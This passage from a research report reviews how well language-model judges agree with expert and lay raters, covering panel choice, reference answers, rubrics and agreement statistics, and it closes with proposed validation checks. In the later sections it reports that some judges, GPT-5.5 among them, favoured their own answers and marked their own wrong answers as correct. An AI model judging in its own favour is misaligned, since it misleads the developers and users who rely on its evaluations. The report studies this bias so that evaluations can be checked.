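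GPT-4 also judged clarity differently from the experts. It tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted plain language and a sensible order. One psychologist liked a short list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These experts, like the teachers in Google's arena, were probably thinking of a reader who could easily be overwhelmed. Professionals do not always prefer brevity, though, as JudgmentBench's lawyers mostly chose the longer answer.

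### One judge and two panels

Not all model judges match lay raters more closely than experts, as GPT-4 did. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a model judge that matched experts more closely on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, score the same summaries, then correlated its scores with each panel's average.

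| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer who tested this judge only against the crowdworkers would have concluded that it was useless, even though the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than it did. A stronger judge would not have changed that conclusion. Across six versions of the model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

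The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so they were not answering at random. Narayanan measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between systems and how much from differences between articles. Differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, which is no more than chance would produce. Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores.

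Suppose several crowdworkers each give 4 to all sixteen summaries of a clear article and 2 to all sixteen summaries of a confusing one. They will agree with one another, but their scores can't show which system writes better summaries. The usual check on a panel, the reliability of its average score, would not reveal this problem. For coherence, that reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels look sound.

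The result does not prove that the experts were right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts scored the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round. This would make the experts agree more with each other, but it doesn't explain why a model that never saw their scores also agreed with them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, also agreed much more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, both judges and the crowdworkers had negative agreement with the experts.

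Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-4 agreed more with lay people on diet and mental health, while these judges agreed more with experts on summaries. Most people have a preference between two pieces of diet advice, but scoring a summary for consistency requires checking it against the article, which a hurried crowdworker may not do.

### What lay people prefer and what they miss

Experts and lay people can also prefer different models. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons from Scale AI's chat application, where contributors sometimes choose between two answers to their own questions. They took each contributor's profession from their résumé. Adding profession to a statistical model of the votes significantly improved its predictions, even after they controlled for the topic of the question. On coding tasks, software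 engineers ranked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did.

Everyone wrote their own questions, so these groups judged different answers. Professionals asked harder questions. For example, 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine counted as highly difficult. Software engineers may therefore have favoured Claude because it handled difficult code better, not because they had different standards. To separate these explanations, engineers and other people would have to judge the same pairs of answers.

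Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, did give both groups the same material. Their study looked at how GPT-5.6 responds to people in distress. The model answered 2,991 Reddit posts three times each, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The team wanted to know how much each reply did three things:

- soothe, by comforting the user
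- reframe, by offering another way to see the situation
- endorse, by agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was to blame

Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme judged 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay raters judged the same 60 and 30 others, with about three raters per reply. Two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, judged nearly all the replies. By the models' scores, the friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the standard version, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite.

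Lay raters often missed endorsement. Both trained raters marked it as present in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters also marked it in 18 of those (60%), compared with 86% for soothing and 67% for reframing. The 30 instances were presumably the clearer cases, since the trained raters agreed less about endorsement than about the other two behaviours.

The lay raters also found the two versions about equally helpful, scoring the friend version 2.87 and the therapist version 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A test of lay preferences would have shown almost no difference between them, even though they behave differently in a way clinicians may care about. Endorsement can be appropriate, because some users have been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues did not measure its effect on mental health.

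### Judging questions that the judge can't answer

A judge without legal knowledge may reward a confident mistake. For example, a model that would itself get the deadline in the lease letter wrong by a month may not mark Answer B down for the same error.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this mainly with finance questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and each pair took about an hour to write and check. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the year. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, with the same financial professionals marking the finance answers. The team left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no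 clear verdict.

The models then acted as judges, each picking the correct answer from a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The team sorted the results by whether the judge had answered that question correctly itself. It also tested the judges with no reference answer, with their own answer and with one written by a person. The table shows kappa between four of the judges and the human verdicts.

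| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
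| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer (kappa 0.78) and poorly on the rest (0.30). If a kappa of 0 means picking the right answer half the time, these values correspond to picking it about 89% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o did even worse when it used its own wrong answer as the reference. A human reference almost eliminated the difference between the two groups of questions, and with one, the small Qwen model judged the hard questions better than GPT-4o did without a reference.

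Part of this gain may come from the set-up, because the annotators saw the same reference answers as the judge. A judge that compares each answer with the reference will agree with people who do the same. This hardly matters for questions with a single right answer, as long as the reference is right.

A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. In a further test, where judges marked single answers, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references the team had deliberately made wrong. Developers could therefore have a model draft the references and pay experts only to check them. The checking is necessary because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or reached the right result by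 invalid reasoning.

The best models are now far ahead of all these judges and would get many more of the questions right. But developers want to test new models on hard questions, and a judge about as able as the model being tested will also get some of those wrong. Reference answers are also less useful for much of the work covered in this report. A judge can use one to check the deadline in a lease letter, but not to decide which of two research ideas deserves a year's work.

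### Checking single items on a rubric

Model judges do best when an expert has already decided what to look for. In *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI collected 1,100 law and finance tasks from 182 professionals, who wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, such as whether the answer discusses a particular section of the tax code. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years of experience.

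For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three model judges marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

| Judge | Average kappa with the experts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Second expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two of the models agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On another measure, macro F1, the experts scored slightly higher (0.813 against 0.802 and 0.801), so the results don't show that the models did better.

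The task explains much of this success. The instructions required each criterion to cover one point, to have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and to contain all the information needed to apply it. The person who wrote the criterion supplied the legal knowledge, and the judge mainly had to read carefully. A lay rater might have done nearly as well, although PRBench did not test this. The result does not show that o4-mini could choose the better of two legal memos without a rubric.

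Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, found something similar when model judges compared answers with a known correct answer. People doing the same task agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the 54 models tested agreed with those people about as well or slightly better.

Newer models may be catching up with experts on less structured tasks. In *InsightPro*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three experts scored the same 72 research ideas without a checklist of specific points. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, with Qwen3.8-27B the lowest at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, arguably the most important quality in a research plan.

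### Why equal agreement is not enough

A model judge can be as good as one expert and still be a poor replacement for a panel. Suppose each expert picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a model judge does too, and the experts and the judge make mistakes independently of one another. The judge will then agree with an expert in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, as often as two experts agree with each other. But the majority vote of 17 such experts will be right about 96% of the time. If the judge votes 17 times and repeats its mistakes each time, its majority vote will still be right only 70% of the time.

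Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. The emotional support study offers a way to check. If two judges have nothing in common except what they share with the experts, we can estimate how well they should agree with each other:

expected agreement between judges = (J₁ × J₂) / R

J₁ and J₂ are the two judges' agreement with the experts' average score, and R is the reliability of that average. If there are two experts and they agree at level r, then R = 2r / (1 + r). The formula is for correlations, but the kappa that Chi and colleagues used behaves similarly.

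| Behaviour | Qwen and experts | Claude and experts | Expected between the judges | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Reframing | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Endorsing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

On soothing and reframing, Qwen and Claude agreed with each other much more than would be expected from how well each agreed with the experts. Their ratings seem to reflect a common view of these behaviours that the experts do not share, even though the models come from different companies. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 60 replies.

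Pooled model judges can even agree less with experts than a single judge does. In a comparison of four medical tools, Feng and colleagues asked three models to judge the same pairs of answers as their physicians, then compared the resulting rankings of the tools using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three combined. With only four tools, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, so small differences don't mean much. Still, none of the judges came close to the physicians' ranking, though they generally agreed with the physicians on which tool was best.

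GPT-5.5 did so badly as a judge partly because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, whereas the physicians had put those answers last on every criterion. Krumdick and colleagues also found that model judges marked more wrong answers as correct when they had written the answers themselves. Giving the judges a human-written reference answer reduced this bias.

An average agreement figure can hide such favouritism. PRBench pooled the verdicts on GPT-5 and Claude answers, then chose o4-mini, an OpenAI model, as the judge for a ranking that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led. Suppose o4-mini wrongly marks 20 criteria in every 100 for each model. Equal numbers of generous and strict mistakes would cancel out. But if 14 were too generous and 6 too strict for GPT-5, and the reverse for Claude, GPT-5 would be credited with 8 criteria too many and Claude with 8 too few, though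 the error rate would still be 20% for both. PRBench reports no evidence that this happened, but the pooled kappa isn't enough to rule it out.

### When the experts' scores are averaged

Researchers often compare a model judge with the experts' average or majority verdict, but compare each expert only with other individual experts. This favours the judge, because an average contains less random error than one person's score. The law professors' study avoided this by comparing both the Llama-4 judge and each professor with the majority of the other professors.

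In the emotional support study, the two trained raters agreed on endorsement at 0.40, while the judges agreed with their average at 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the models outperformed the experts. A fairer comparison asks how well a third expert would agree with the same average. If agreement behaves like a correlation, the answer is:

third expert's expected agreement = r / √((1 + r) / 2)

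For endorsement this gives 0.40 / √0.70 = 0.48. The judges still score higher, but by a smaller margin, and the trained raters' figure is so uncertain (0.04 to 0.64) that the difference may not be real. On soothing, where the trained raters agreed at 0.80, a third expert should reach 0.84, well above the judges' 0.67 and 0.72.

GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59 in InsightPro is ambiguous in the same way. If it is the average of the model's correlations with individual experts, the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. If it is a correlation with the average of all three experts, the model falls short of the roughly 0.67 expected of a fourth expert.

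*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of correction to three software engineering studies in which people had rated summaries of code, notes describing code changes, and the readability of code. It compared each person with the median of the other raters, and the model judge with the median of all the human raters. By this standard, the best judge from each original study did worse overall than a typical human rater. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges, which included GPT-4.

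He and colleagues show how a model without any skill can appear to beat people on the items that people dispute most, as earlier research had suggested models do. If researchers select items because the raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily agree poorly with each other, but the selection doesn't have this effect on a rater whose ratings weren't used in it. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place on disputed code summaries, that person also appeared to beat the others.

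### Checks before a model replaces experts

A model judge should pass several tests on the same kind of work that it will go on to judge.

- At least three experts should judge the same answers, and researchers should compare the model and each expert in turn with the remaining experts. They should say who the experts were, since Narayanan's judge looked good or useless depending on the panel.
- They should measure how often the verdicts match as well as how well the scores correlate. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer too low. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.
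- They should report agreement for each criterion, because a judge that matches experts on clarity may miss dangerous advice.
- The judge should give the same verdict when the answers swap places. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 11 judges in Ideation Arena, ten were consistent in 71% to 93% of comparisons, but GPT-4o managed only 45%. It should also resist padding that makes an answer longer without adding anything.
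- On questions with a right answer, the judge should have a reference that an expert has checked. Otherwise, researchers should show that it can answer the questions itself.
- Researchers should compare the judge's win rate for each model with the experts' win rate for that model, especially for models from the judge's own company.
- They should plant serious errors in some answers and count how many the judge and the experts each catch.

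Some of these tests need no experts, so they are a cheap way to reject bad judges. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that such screening can't show whether any judge is correct.

The tests also need enough data. If experts agree with each other on 80% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 70%, researchers need about 290 independent pairs for each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the judge reaches 75%, they need about 1,100 for each. A study with 25 questions, like the one with dietitians and psychologists, can detect only very large gaps. Researchers should repeat the tests whenever they change the judge or the models it compares, because a judge that could rank answers from older models may miss the subtler mistakes of newer ones.

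Szymanski and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model judge eliminates the weakest of many models and experts compare the rest. This saves a lot of expert time when the weak models are far behind. However, if GPT-5.5 had judged the medical tools this way, it might well have kept itself and eliminated a system that the physicians preferred. Also sending the experts a random sample of the eliminated models' answers would help them catch such mistakes.
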